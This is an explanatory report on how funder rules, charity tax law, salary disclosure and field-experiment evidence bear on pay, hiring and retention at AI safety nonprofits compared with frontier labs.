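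A funder that has spent months looking for someone to start a particular organization could reasonably offer that person close to a lab salary, since refusing would leave it with no organization. But the candidates with the best lab offers may need the salary least. Someone who has spent three years at Anthropic could own shares worth millions of dollars and might run a nonprofit for $100,000 or less. An equally good engineer from an ordinary software company, with two children and no lab shares, might not be able to accept that salary.

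## Funder rules, tax law and public disclosure that limit salaries

Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund and the UK government's AI Security Institute all fund salaries, and none publishes a maximum salary. Their other rules, especially those on overhead and on when the money arrives, can still limit what a new organization pays. US tax law also penalizes charity leaders who are paid more than their work is worth.

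### What funders ask about pay

Coefficient Giving tells founders in its FAQ that they can pay themselves and their teams competitive salaries, and that anyone put off by the pay should get in touch because it is "usually a solvable problem". It also encourages strong existing grantees to ask for larger salary budgets so they can compete for top talent. But it doesn't define "competitive" or name a benchmark, so a founder has to ask whether a salary of $200,000 or $400,000 would be acceptable.

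The funder keeps some control after approving a budget. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, grantees should take budget changes to their program officer and must return unspent money from a restricted grant unless they get an extension. A founder who fails to fill a $200,000 job therefore can't count on using the money to raise everyone else's pay.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, required charities to list the pay of every employee the grant might support, without naming them. Evaluators could therefore see if one person earned three times as much as the rest. The form set no maximum salary, and neither does the FAQ that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) updated in March. The fund brings in new evaluators for each annual round, so one year's group might accept a salary that the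 next considers extravagant.

The form also included a warning that applicants might receive much less than they requested, and it let them name the smallest grant they would accept. A founder could set that minimum at the total of the two or three salaries the project can't do without. The fund generally does not track what recipients do after a grant, though whoever sends the money may require reports.

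Manifund's regrantors choose which grants to make. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but says it will defer strongly to their judgment, and it scrutinizes grants to their own projects more closely. A test version of the page describing these rules adds that Manifund generally does not let regrantors pay their own salaries.

The size of a regrantor's budget limits pay more than these rules do. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a program in which 10 to 15 regrantors would start with $100,000 each. A regrantor who spent all of it on one employee for a year could pay a salary of about $83,000, assuming on-costs of 20%. Employing one person at METR's minimum for researchers would cost about $343,000, more than the starting budgets of three regrantors combined. Regrantors can pool their money, as four of them did in 2023 to give the research group Timaeus its first $143,000.

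The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and funds safety research, led an international fund called the Alignment Project. Applicants asked twice for suggested salaries. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute referred them to its cost rules and said it had no earlier salary data because this was the fund's first round. The institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows grants to cover salaries, employer taxes and pension contributions, but requires records of the time each person spends on the project. The institute can also refuse any cost that an applicant has not adequately justified.

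Several of the institute's other rules are awkward for a new organization. It does not pay for setting up a legal entity, and it excludes contingency costs, which would probably rule out the $10,000 buffer in Lyptus's $100,000 request. It also normally pays monthly in arrears, so a team with a payroll of £40,000 a month needs at least that much in the bank to pay its first salaries, and more if the first payment is late. The institute may make one payment in advance, only in exceptional cases. The program awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000. It is now closed, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar program is unlikely in 2026.

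Other funders also commonly ask for detailed budgets. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, asks for a cost breakdown with the application and a more detailed one before signing, according to its *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 Proposal Guidelines*. The Rockefeller Foundation, a large American foundation outside AI safety, asks for each person's title, share of time and salary in its *Project Budget Guidance* (2024), though it accepts a combined salary figure. When salaries are listed individually, a funder can work out the full-time rate, which is $200,000 a year for someone listed at half time for $100,000.

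A grantmaker with no published cap may still have a benchmark in mind, as the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) did with roughly 70% of industry pay. Founders can therefore make a proposed salary easier to assess by giving the benchmark with it, as in "$210,000, which is 70% of the median for research engineers".

### Limits on overhead

Funders are more explicit about overhead, or indirect costs, which are expenses such as accounting and rent that support the whole organization. The table applies three published limits to a $600,000 budget. The 10% limit comes from *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

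| Funder | Limit on overhead | Most overhead in a $600,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, outside universities | typically 15% of direct costs | $78,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | 10% of direct costs | $55,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, simplest option | 20% of labor costs | $96,000, if labor costs $480,000 |

The UK institute also lets applicants calculate their own overhead and claim more, but it has to review the figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's old form limited overhead to 15% of the request, but only for charities with at least 100 employees, so the limit did not affect new organizations.

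These limits do not affect researchers' salaries, which are direct costs, but they can affect the salary of the person who runs payroll, hiring and the office. An operations manager on $100,000 costs $120,000 with on-costs. That is more than any limit in the table, and the limits also have to cover rent. A founder might respond by offering that person less or by doing the work themselves without pay.

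The better solution is to show that the manager works directly on the project. The UK institute counts project managers as direct staff if they do, and a new organization with only one project can often truthfully say that its manager does. The organization should agree on this with the funder before submitting the budget, because part of the salary could go unfunded if the funder reclassifies the job later.

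### A formal cap: the NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, limits salaries in a way that AI safety funders do not. Congress has required a limit since 1990. NIH's *Guidance on Salary Limitation for Grants and Cooperative Agreements FY 2026* (2026) sets the limit at $228,000 a year from 11 January 2026, the salary of a senior grade of federal official. Since October 2024, the limit has also covered executives whose pay is charged to grants as overhead.

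The cap limits how much of a salary an employer can charge to the grant, but the employee can earn more. In an older notice, the NIH said that an employer may pay the rest from non-federal money. The University of Oklahoma tells its researchers that the part above the cap must come from funds outside their sponsored grants. If a researcher earning $350,000 worked full-time on the project, the grant would pay $228,000 and the employer $122,000. If they spent half their time on it, the grant would pay $114,000 and the employer $61,000 for that half.

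A university can supplement salaries from tuition, donations and its endowment, but a new AI safety organization may have only one grant, so the same rule would in practice cap what its staff earn. A $228,000 cap would allow the $178,000 salary that Kidd found most common in 2023, but not METR's lowest research salary.

The older notice exempted consultants from the cap, though their fees still had to be reasonable. An organization under such a rule would have a reason to hire its most expensive specialists as contractors, even for work that needs an employee.

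When a funder publishes a salary cap, applicants know the most they can request. Founders who have to guess what a funder will accept may ask for too little, as Joel Becker thought Lyptus did. But a published cap can become the amount everyone requests, which may be one reason funders prefer to judge each budget separately.

### What US charity law allows

US law sets no maximum salary for charities. A charity with the usual tax exemption, under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, may pay insiders reasonable compensation for their work but must not otherwise let its income enrich them, which lawyers call private inurement. *Process for selecting grantees*, by Manifold for Charity, the charity behind Manifund, shows that its grant agreement repeats this ban.

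Treasury regulations define reasonable compensation as what similar enterprises would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. These enterprises can be taxable companies or charities, so a safety nonprofit can use lab salaries as evidence if the jobs are alike. Lab equity is probably weaker evidence, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could argue that a two-person charity's circumstances are too different from those of a company worth $1.5 trillion. The test applies to total compensation, including bonuses and most benefits.

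Anyone with substantial influence over a charity faces a penalty for being paid more than is reasonable. This includes board members, chief executives and their close relatives, and having founded the organization counts as evidence of influence. If a founder's work is worth $250,000 a year and the charity pays $350,000, the founder has to return the extra $100,000 with interest and pay a 25% tax on it, or $25,000. A founder who doesn't return the money in time owes a further 200% tax, or $200,000. Board members who knowingly approved the salary can owe 10%, or $10,000 between them.

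A board can make such a challenge much less likely to succeed. If it takes three steps, the law presumes that the pay is reasonable, and the IRS needs contrary evidence to overcome the presumption:

1. Board members with no conflict of interest approve the salary in advance.
2. They base the decision on suitable data about comparable pay.
3. They promptly record what they decided and why.

Pay data from three comparable organizations in similar places is enough for an organization with annual receipts below $1 million, such as the $600,000 nonprofit. Larger organizations need fuller evidence, such as a salary survey. Written offers from similar institutions competing for the same person also count, though a board shouldn't assume that a lab qualifies as a similar institution.

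The first step is often the hardest for a new group. Two co-founders who make up most of the board can't approve each other's salaries and still get the presumption, because each gains from the other's vote. They need independent board members who are willing to refuse them. The procedure is optional, and skipping it doesn't make a salary unreasonable, but it weakens the founder's position if the IRS questions the salary.

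The penalty does not apply to the fixed salary in an engineer's first written contract with a charity if the engineer had no influence over the charity before signing. This exemption does not cover bonuses set at the board's discretion, and it usually won't help founders who already run the organization when they start to draw a salary.

The rules therefore allow near-lab pay when a board can find good comparisons. Fixed-discount pay should rarely cause trouble because it is set below the market rate. Needs-based pay carries a less obvious risk because the legal test concerns the value of the work. A founder who needs $150,000 for a job that pays $100,000 elsewhere could be legally overpaid, even if they live modestly. An American group that copied AIM's policy, which ignores market pay, would still have to compare its leaders' salaries with the market.

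Since 2018, tax-exempt employers have owed a separate 21% tax on most annual pay above $1 million. The tax originally covered each organization's five best-paid employees and anyone who had been in that group in an earlier year. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 extended it to all employees for tax years beginning after 31 December 2025.

No seed-funded organization is likely to owe the 21% tax on pay above $1 million. The highest salary METR advertised in August 2026 was $579,000. But a richer nonprofit that tried to replace a lab's equity with cash could reach the threshold. If it paid someone $1.5 million, it would owe 21% of $500,000, or $105,000, on top of the salary. Pay from related organizations also counts, so a nonprofit that controls a company must add together what each pays the same person.

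### UK rules for founders and high earners

Britain has no general cap on charity salaries either, but it restricts pay for trustees, the members of a charity's board. Trustees normally serve unpaid, and a trustee can't take a salary as chief executive unless the charity's governing document, the law or the regulator allows it. Many founders who need an income therefore give up their board seat and work as employees, under a board that can refuse them a raise.

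The main disclosure rule requires charities that prepare full accounts to report how many employees earned more than £60,000 (about $80,000), in bands of £10,000 and excluding employer pension contributions. An employee on £72,000 appears as one person in the band from £70,000 to £80,000. The smallest charities can often prepare simpler accounts without this disclosure.

The accounts do not name these employees, but in a team of four readers can usually guess easily who they are. The threshold is also low for AI research. The average salary at Lyptus, just under $90,000, would exceed it, as would much of AIM's new range of £40,000 to £90,000.

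### Public salaries and the fear of donors

American disclosure is more personal because Form 990 names individuals. Apart from the leaders, it lists only the five best-paid employees who earn more than $100,000, so it omits most well-paid staff at a large charity. But at a new organization with two founders and five researchers, it lists everyone who earns more than $100,000.

Salaries are disclosed late. A charity whose financial year ends in December has to file by the middle of the following May, and can get another six months. Pay for January 2027 may therefore not become public until November 2028, long after a one-year seed grant has run out. Disclosure can't influence the first donors, but it can influence later ones, and a founder who expects this may hold salaries down from the start.

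Anyone can estimate pay from Manifund's records much sooner than from a tax return, because Manifund publishes the recipient, size and purpose of each regrant. Its account of regranting mentions $7,200 that Joel Becker gave the AI consciousness researcher Rob Long in 2023 for five weeks' work, which is an annual rate of about $75,000.

People who work in nonprofits often say that disclosing salaries holds down executive pay, because donors who see a high salary may give elsewhere. This can also limit pay for other staff. If a director accepts $180,000 to avoid criticism, it becomes awkward to pay an engineer $300,000, even if the engineer could earn far more at a frontier lab.

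Grantmaking foundations also have to disclose what their leaders earn, but those with a single rich donor don't need to attract others, and they often pay more than the groups they fund. The Bezos Family Foundation, which gives away about $150 million a year, advertised a salary of $500,000 to $700,000 for a new president. This suggests that disclosure limits salaries mainly at organizations that could lose donors. But foundations also have more money and different jobs to fill, so disclosure can't explain the whole difference in pay.

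In a 2014 study of American charities, the accounting scholars Steven Balsam and Erica Harris found that donations fell after news coverage of high chief-executive pay. This is better evidence about publicity than about disclosure on a tax return, because news coverage reaches many people who would never read one. The study also covered charities in general, many of which depend on donations from the public, so its result may apply less to organizations that don't.

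The clearest example in AI safety comes from only one person, a prospective donor who suggested that Lightcone halve its salaries in response to figures it had supplied during a fundraiser. A group that relies on many small donors has more reason to worry about such reactions than one with a single large grant.

The field's biggest funders are much less likely to react to salaries on a Form 990, because they can see the budget before they give. Coefficient Giving also wants strong grantees to consider paying more. METR has advertised salaries above $500,000 and continued to grow, so high public pay does not seem to keep an established group from getting funding. A first-year organization has no such record, and it can't know which donors looked at its salaries and never got in touch.

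Disclosure can also push pay up. A board that needs three comparable salaries can find them in other charities' tax returns, the same source Kidd used. A founder on $90,000 who learns that directors of similar groups earn $180,000 has a good argument for a raise, and the board has the evidence it needs to approve one.

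## Whether lower pay selects for commitment

Some organizations keep salaries low even when their donors would pay more, because they expect low pay to deter people who don't care about the mission. The Long-Term Future Fund hoped its 70% rule would deter opportunists. AIM once held a similar view, but came to think that low pay also selects for people with money of their own. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on this with AI safety jobs, but economists have run several with health workers and other public servants in poorer countries.

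### Who accepts a low salary

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, describe the choice with a simple model. Leaving out some details, a person accepts a job if

S + M > V,

where S is the salary, M is what the mission is worth to that person in dollars a year, and V is their best outside offer. If a nonprofit pays $100,000, someone with a $350,000 lab offer will accept only if the mission is worth more than $250,000 a year to them. Someone whose best alternative pays $90,000 will accept even if the mission is worth nothing to them.

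The model leaves out what people need to live on, so the example below adds a minimum income that the salary must cover. All five candidates are invented.

| Candidate | Outside offer | Value of the mission | Minimum income | Lowest acceptable salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed researcher with few needs | $350,000 | $270,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Committed researcher with two children and a mortgage | $350,000 | $270,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
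| Moderately committed researcher | $350,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $250,000 |
| Indifferent researcher | $350,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $350,000 |
| Indifferent applicant with poor prospects | $90,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $90,000 |

At $100,000 the nonprofit can hire the committed researcher with few needs, but also the indifferent applicant with poor prospects. It loses the parent, who cares just as much about the mission. Higher salaries change the mix:

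| Salary | Candidates who would accept | Average value they place on the mission |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2 | $135,000 |
| $175,000 | 3 | $180,000 |
| $260,000 | 4 | $160,000 |
| $400,000 | 5 | $128,000 |

Average commitment rises at first, because $175,000 is enough for the parent, and then falls as higher salaries attract people who care less. Other candidates would give other averages, but the example shows that the lowest salary does not necessarily attract the most committed group.

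A founder can learn something about commitment from the size of the pay cut a person takes, but not from the salary alone. Even a large pay cut is ambiguous, because people may accept one for anything they like about a job. Someone might give up $150,000 a year for shorter hours or a better résumé.

Dal Bó and colleagues point out that the effect of higher pay also depends on whether more able people tend to be more motivated. If ability and motivation are unrelated, raising the salary lowers applicants' average motivation. But suppose three people value the mission at $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the more motivated ones are also more able, with outside offers of $60,000, $110,000 and $160,000. They would accept salaries above $50,000, $90,000 and $130,000. A salary of $100,000 attracts only the two least motivated, while $140,000 also attracts the most motivated.

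### Mexico: higher pay, no loss of motivation

In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 people to work in 167 of the country's poorest municipalities, some of them troubled by drug cartels. The new staff would find out which public services were missing and help local authorities provide them. Dal Bó and colleagues randomly assigned the advertised salary, which was 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 localities and 3,750 pesos in 41 others. In all, 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam covering reasoning, personality and motivation for public service.

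| | At 3,750 pesos | Change at 5,000 pesos |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per locality | 18 | almost 5 more (not statistically significant) |
| Monthly pay in previous job | 3,480 pesos | 819 pesos more |
| Score on a 12-question reasoning test | 8.5 | 0.5 higher |
| Index of public service motivation | 0 | 0.09 higher |
| Did charity work in the past year | 60.5% | 9.6 points lower |
| Volunteered in the past year | 71% | no significant change |
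| Accepted the job, among those selected for an offer | 42.9% | 15.1 points higher |

Higher pay attracted more able applicants, who reported being slightly more motivated to serve the public. The motivation index averages standardized test scores, so a difference of 0.09 is small, and the drop in charity work suggests lower motivation. Applicants answered the questions during a hiring exam, so they had a reason to exaggerate, though Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that they did. The results are stronger evidence that higher pay didn't reduce motivation than that it increased it. The experiment measured who applied and who accepted, but not how well they did the job.

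The lower salary lost candidates assigned to posts far from home. The government assigned each selected candidate to a municipality at random. Among candidates it reached, about 80% accepted a post within 100 kilometers of home at either salary. For posts more than 200 kilometers away, acceptance stayed around 80% at the higher salary but fell to 25% at the lower one. Distance has little to do with how much someone cares about public service, so the lower salary partly selected people who happened to live near their posts.

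### Uganda: higher pay, less committed recruits

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that the prospect of higher earnings discouraged socially motivated people from applying. BRAC, a large development organization, was recruiting women in rural Uganda to visit households, give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. Recruits received no salary but could keep the profit from selling goods such as soap, salt and painkillers.

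*Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno, 2015) contains an earlier version of the study that describes the design in detail. BRAC recruited from its microfinance groups in 315 villages and randomly gave each group one of three leaflets. The leaflets advertised monthly earnings of "at least" 7,000 Ugandan shillings, an average of 30,000, or "up to" 200,000. All three figures came from a survey of women already doing the job, so the leaflets varied only expected earnings.

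*Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes an experiment in which recruitment leaflets advertised different earnings. The leaflet with the highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. Women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they saw the highest figure, but women who had volunteered were 36% less likely to.

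The difference persisted among the 301 women BRAC hired. When Deserranno let them donate privately to a health charity, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest. Over two years they were 14 percentage points more likely to quit, and they carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers.

Some of the quitting was probably due to disappointment, since few women could earn close to 200,000 shillings. Deserranno found that the gap in quitting shrank by 40% after accounting for how socially motivated the women were. The rest of the gap could be due to broken expectations or other causes. A nonprofit that states a salary in a contract and pays it would not cause this kind of disappointment.

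To find out why volunteers stayed away, Deserranno showed the same leaflets to 6,844 women in other villages and asked about the job. About 40% of those who saw the lowest pay figure thought women did this work mainly for money rather than to improve health, compared with 47% of those who saw the highest. The women who saw the highest figure also expected the job to involve more selling. BRAC was new to these villages, so the women used the pay to guess what sort of job it was.

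The leaflet with the middle figure did not change how women saw the job or significantly reduce applications from volunteers, and it attracted more women who had never volunteered. This suggests that a moderate raise can widen the applicant pool without driving committed people away. However, recruits who had seen the middle figure were 8 points more likely to quit than those who had seen the lowest.

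BRAC responded by describing the role more clearly as volunteering and saying less about the earnings.

### Zambia: ambitious recruits who did better work

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested a different kind of self-interest, the desire for career advancement. Zambia's government was creating a new job for rural health workers, who could later train as nurses or doctors. Recruitment posters emphasized this career path in 24 randomly chosen districts and helping the community in the other 24. Neither poster mentioned pay, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about salaries.

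The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results, and 25% of these applicants hoped for a higher-ranking health job, compared with 19% of those who saw the community posters. The career-poster applicants scored slightly lower on prosociality, a measure of concern for the community (2.34 against 2.51), but that difference could easily be chance.

Local panels then interviewed the applicants and chose two for each health post. The chosen workers had the same average prosociality, 2.55, whichever poster had attracted them. If the panels had picked at random, the typical scores would have been 2.46 with the career posters and 2.54 with the community ones.

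The panels cared most about ability. An applicant with no outstanding qualities had a 9% chance of selection. Being among the top three in exam results added 15 to 19 percentage points, while being among the top three for prosociality added only 3 to 7. Ashraf and colleagues explain that people with excellent alternatives apply for a modest rural job only if they care about it, so choosing the ablest applicants also tends to select committed ones.

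The government told all the recruits about the career path after hiring them and trained them together for a year, so any later difference in their work should come mainly from who had applied. Over the next 18 months, workers recruited with the career posters each made 94 (29%) more household visits than the others and were no more likely to leave. The share of underweight young children was 25% lower in the areas they served.

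### Why the experiments disagree

Deserranno's explanation is that applicants infer more about a job from its pay when they know little about the employer. Mexican applicants knew what the federal government was, and its job had no commercial side. The Ugandan women had only just joined BRAC's microfinance groups, and the job combined health work with selling, so high earnings made the job look more like a sales job.

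The number of applicants probably mattered too. In Zambia, the panels interviewed 4.7 applicants for each position and could choose those who were both able and committed. BRAC also looked for women who wanted to help their community, but it could choose only from the two or three who applied for each vacancy, and it interviewed them quickly.

Changing the recruitment message may also have less effect than these experiments suggest. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a later set of research slides on public health services, reports that financial incentives and monitoring by local communities made a difference, but changes to recruitment had little effect.

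Like BRAC, a new AI safety organization will be unknown to many of its applicants. If it offers $300,000, some may suspect that it is really a technology start-up. The risk is greatest for a company that plans to sell products and use the profits for safety research, as Jessica Rumbelow's did. But AI researchers can read an organization's plans and question its founder before applying, which the Ugandan women had little chance to do. A founder who wants to pay well can reduce the risk by explaining the salary in the job advertisement and describing how staff will spend their time.

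### Scientists who pay to do science

The experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia involved people with very different careers from AI researchers. The closest evidence about researchers comes from economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), which examined job offers to biologists finishing their first postdoctoral position. Only some employers let researchers publish their findings and continue their own projects. If scientists value this freedom, employers that offer it should be able to pay less.

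Stern mainly compared job offers made to the same person. Better scientists tend to get offers with both more freedom and more money, which hides any trade-off between the two when different people are compared. The sample was 164 offers to 66 people who each had more than one, according to *Scientific workforce*, MIT lecture notes by Williams (2015). Science-oriented employers offered them roughly 20% less, a difference that disappeared when offers were not compared within each person.

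This shows that employers can pay less for work that researchers value, but it doesn't necessarily show that the researchers care about the public benefit. Williams notes that they may want publications to help them get a better job later. An AI researcher could likewise accept low pay at a safety nonprofit to publish a few papers and then move to a lab.

A later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, *The Price of Silence*, asked how much more an industry job would have to pay if it restricted publishing. The answers varied widely, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly for their careers wanted less money to give it up than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More capable and better-trained scientists wanted more money than their peers.

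An average discount of 20% therefore hides large differences between people. If safety researchers vary as much, a nonprofit that pays everyone 20% below their outside offer will keep some who would have accepted a 50% cut and lose others who would have accepted only 10%. The survey also somewhat supports the idea that ability and commitment go together, since the abler scientists would give up more pay to be able to publish. But abler people usually have better outside offers too, and the survey doesn't show whether those offers rise faster with ability than the amount people would give up.

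### Screening without low pay

An employer can also screen for ability and commitment directly. A work test has candidates do a short piece of the job, such as reproducing an experiment or criticizing a research plan. A low salary doesn't screen out people whose outside offers are poor because they can't do the work, but a work test is good at catching them. Paying eight finalists $500 each for a day's test costs $4,000, less than 1% of a $600,000 seed grant, although someone also has to design the test and grade it.

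Commitment is harder to test, because candidates know what the employer wants to hear. Past behavior is probably better evidence than interview answers. In Uganda, women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to quit. A safety organization could ask what candidates have already done, such as unpaid research or turning down a better-paid job. But this test favors people who could afford to work for free, much as low pay does.

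Suppose a low salary attracts 10 applicants, 6 of them committed, and a higher salary attracts 30, 12 of them committed. Suppose also that the founder's interviews and checks pass 80% of committed applicants and 20% of the rest.

| | Low salary | Higher salary |
|---|---|---|
| Committed share of applicants | 60% | 40% |
| Committed applicants who pass | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Other applicants who pass | 0.8 | 3.6 |
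| Committed share of those who pass | 86% | 73% |

Screening reduces the difference between the two groups but does not remove it. But the higher salary gives the founder twice as many committed finalists to choose among on ability. This matters more to an organization that needs an unusual skill than to one with plenty of suitable applicants.

In the Zambian study, exam scores and the other traits that Ashraf and colleagues measured explained only 44% of the difference in household visits between the two groups of workers. The rest came from qualities they had not measured, so a founder using similar tests might miss much of what makes one group of applicants better than another.

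A verified outside offer also helps. If a candidate shows a written offer of $350,000 and accepts $200,000, the founder knows the candidate values the job, apart from salary, at least $150,000 a year more than the alternative, whatever the reason. A candidate with no other offer may be just as committed, so the founder shouldn't treat the lack of one as a bad sign.

### Lab offers and the limits of the evidence

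The Mexican experiment tested salaries close to what applicants had earned before. Their last jobs had paid an average of 4,276 pesos a month, between the two advertised salaries, and only 14% were employed when they applied. US safety nonprofits typically pay half or less of what Anthropic advertises for alignment research, not counting equity. A nonprofit that raised a $100,000 salary by a third, as in Mexico, would still pay almost $217,000 less than a lab offering $350,000. The experiment is therefore little guide to how many people with such lab offers would accept the nonprofit job.

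If the model is right, though, a nonprofit can pay much more and still deter people with lab offers who only want money. A researcher who could earn $1 million a year at a lab, including equity, would give up about $714,000 by taking METR's minimum research salary of $285,548. Even if the nonprofit paid nearly as much as the lab, an opportunist with both offers should prefer the lab.

High pay is more likely to attract opportunists who have no lab offer. An engineer earning $200,000 at an ordinary technology company would earn about $86,000 more at METR, so accepting the job is not evidence of commitment. A small nonprofit that pays this much needs good work tests, and its founder has to find time to run them. Setting pay at a fixed discount to what each candidate could earn elsewhere avoids this problem if the employer estimates outside pay correctly.

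Lab salaries do not settle the question either. Anthropic's advertised salaries are no lower for alignment researchers than for comparable engineers, which might suggest that people do not accept less to work on safety. But fewer people are qualified for alignment research, which pushes their pay up and could offset any discount. A lab may also pay everyone of the same grade a similar amount.

An experiment like Mexico's would be difficult in AI safety. A new organization may hire only three people in its first year, and candidates would object if they learned that it was advertising the same job at two salaries. Stern's method is more practical because it needs only the offers people already receive, and the field could match his sample of 66 people. A training program such as MATS could ask its graduates which offers they received, what each paid in cash and equity, and which they accepted.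 A year or two later, employers could report how well those who took a large pay cut had done compared with those who took a small one.

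## How the pay gap affects hiring and retention

In the summer of 2026, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times its size and could raise the funds to grow, but couldn't find enough talent. When 金融界 summarized the interview on 3 August, METR had 35 staff and was offering pay of up to about $503,000. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, and wanted the whole field to be ten times larger.

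Barnes was describing a shortage of people relative to a very large hiring goal. An organization that wants to triple from 35 people has to find 70 more who can do unusual work, while a founder who needs two may still be able to hire them by paying more.

### Why METR is short of people

One explanation is that few people can do the work at any salary. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that technical organizations most lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. A group that can afford five juniors still can't use them if nobody has time to guide them, so it looks for people who need little guidance. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reported that employers struggled to find people who could lead work independently and who also cared about AI risk.

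MATS Research's write-up doesn't mention salaries or report how many candidates turned down offers, or why. But hiring managers mostly see the people who apply. If a senior engineer doesn't apply because of a nonprofit's pay range, the manager just sees a shortage of senior engineers. MATS Research trains people for these jobs, so it had more reason to ask about skills than about pay.

The lack of equity is another possible cause. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR's pay is similar to a lab's but comes without stock, and that more lab employees might join despite this if AI had a clear system of regulation. He seems to regard the missing stock as a drawback that people might accept if outside evaluators had an established role. Replacing it with cash for METR's 35 staff would cost about $29 million a year, based on Anthropic's average accounting cost for equity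 of $830,000 per employee per year.

Labs also offer things that neither cash nor equity can buy. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) points out that lab researchers use models months ahead of those the public has. It cites an OpenAI estimate that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for the company's median researcher for every day of human labor. Some safety work can also be done only inside labs. MATS Research gives the example of making a commercial model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions.

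The pay gap affects hiring and retention less at METR than at most nonprofits. METR accepts computing power from the labs and tests some of their models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A three-person group on a seed grant usually has no such arrangement.

METR's cash salaries are already close to those at frontier labs, so low cash pay can't be the main reason for its staff shortage. More likely causes are a lack of experienced candidates and the lack of equity in its pay. METR is a poor guide to organizations that pay $90,000, because they have a large cash gap in addition to these two problems. A raise could therefore help them more than it would help METR.

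### Which jobs the gap affects most

The pay gap probably does the most damage in hiring and keeping senior researchers, because frontier labs want the same people and junior researchers depend on them for supervision. Suppose a nonprofit has money for a senior researcher and three juniors whom that person would supervise, but the senior candidate turns down $200,000 and would accept $300,000. With on-costs of 20%, the higher salary would cost an extra $120,000 a year. Since the juniors can't start without a supervisor, the extra money makes all four hires possible, at $30,000 a year for each.

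The same reasoning applies to the $600,000 seed grant, which leaves $400,000 for a year's salaries. The founder could hire four juniors at $100,000 each, or one senior researcher at $220,000 and two juniors at $90,000. If the founder has no time to supervise, the smaller team will probably get more done.

**Junior researchers.** Low pay does not seem to keep juniors out of the field, because far more of them want to enter than organizations can take. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and together they should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight safety organizations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count covers only advertised jobs at organizations with public job feeds, but that limitation cannot explain such a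 large imbalance.

Keeping junior researchers may be harder than hiring them. After two years of supervised research, they have much of the experience labs look for, and the nonprofit then has to compete with lab offers. MATS has reported that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but that figure includes safety jobs at labs, so it doesn't measure how many stayed at nonprofits.

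AI could make the pay gap a bigger problem for hiring. Organizations told MATS Research that they expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, because AI agents will do more of it. Experienced engineers get more out of those agents because they notice badly designed code that juniors tend to accept. If nonprofits stop training juniors, they will depend even more on hiring experienced people away from labs.

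**Operations staff.** Labs' research salaries matter less for people who run finance, hiring and programs, but these jobs are also hard to fill. In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organizations, who found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI (Conor Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). Few of these candidates could get a million-dollar research job at a lab, so it is hard to blame the shortage on labs' research pay.

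Pay differences within the safety field may matter more than the gap with frontier labs. Students who organize university AI safety groups could become good program managers, but most would rather be researchers, partly because technical jobs tend to pay better. In 2024, METR offered $150,000 to $200,000 for a technical recruiter and up to $365,000 for research scientists. A modestly higher salary may be enough to win over an operations candidate, and it might have won over the candidates AIM lost.

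**Founders.** It is harder to say whether pay limits the number of founders. Coefficient Giving is advertising for them, but nobody has published good data on how many capable people considered founding an organization and decided against it. The incentives are weak, because a researcher who becomes a founder takes on fundraising, management and the risk of failure, often for no more money than a research job would pay.

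Founders may also have to live without pay until the first grant arrives, as Coordinal's did. Slow funding can matter as much as small salaries. Luthien, a small safety organization, decided in 2026 to change from a nonprofit to a public-benefit corporation. It said grants arrived too slowly to keep up with its market, and it was still waiting for the IRS to approve its tax-deductible status. It had also joined a start-up program that accepted only for-profit companies.

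### Reasons people give for their choices

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives three main reasons for the move: the job might be the best way to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI, it suited his skills, and it offered direct experience of things he had only written about from a distance.

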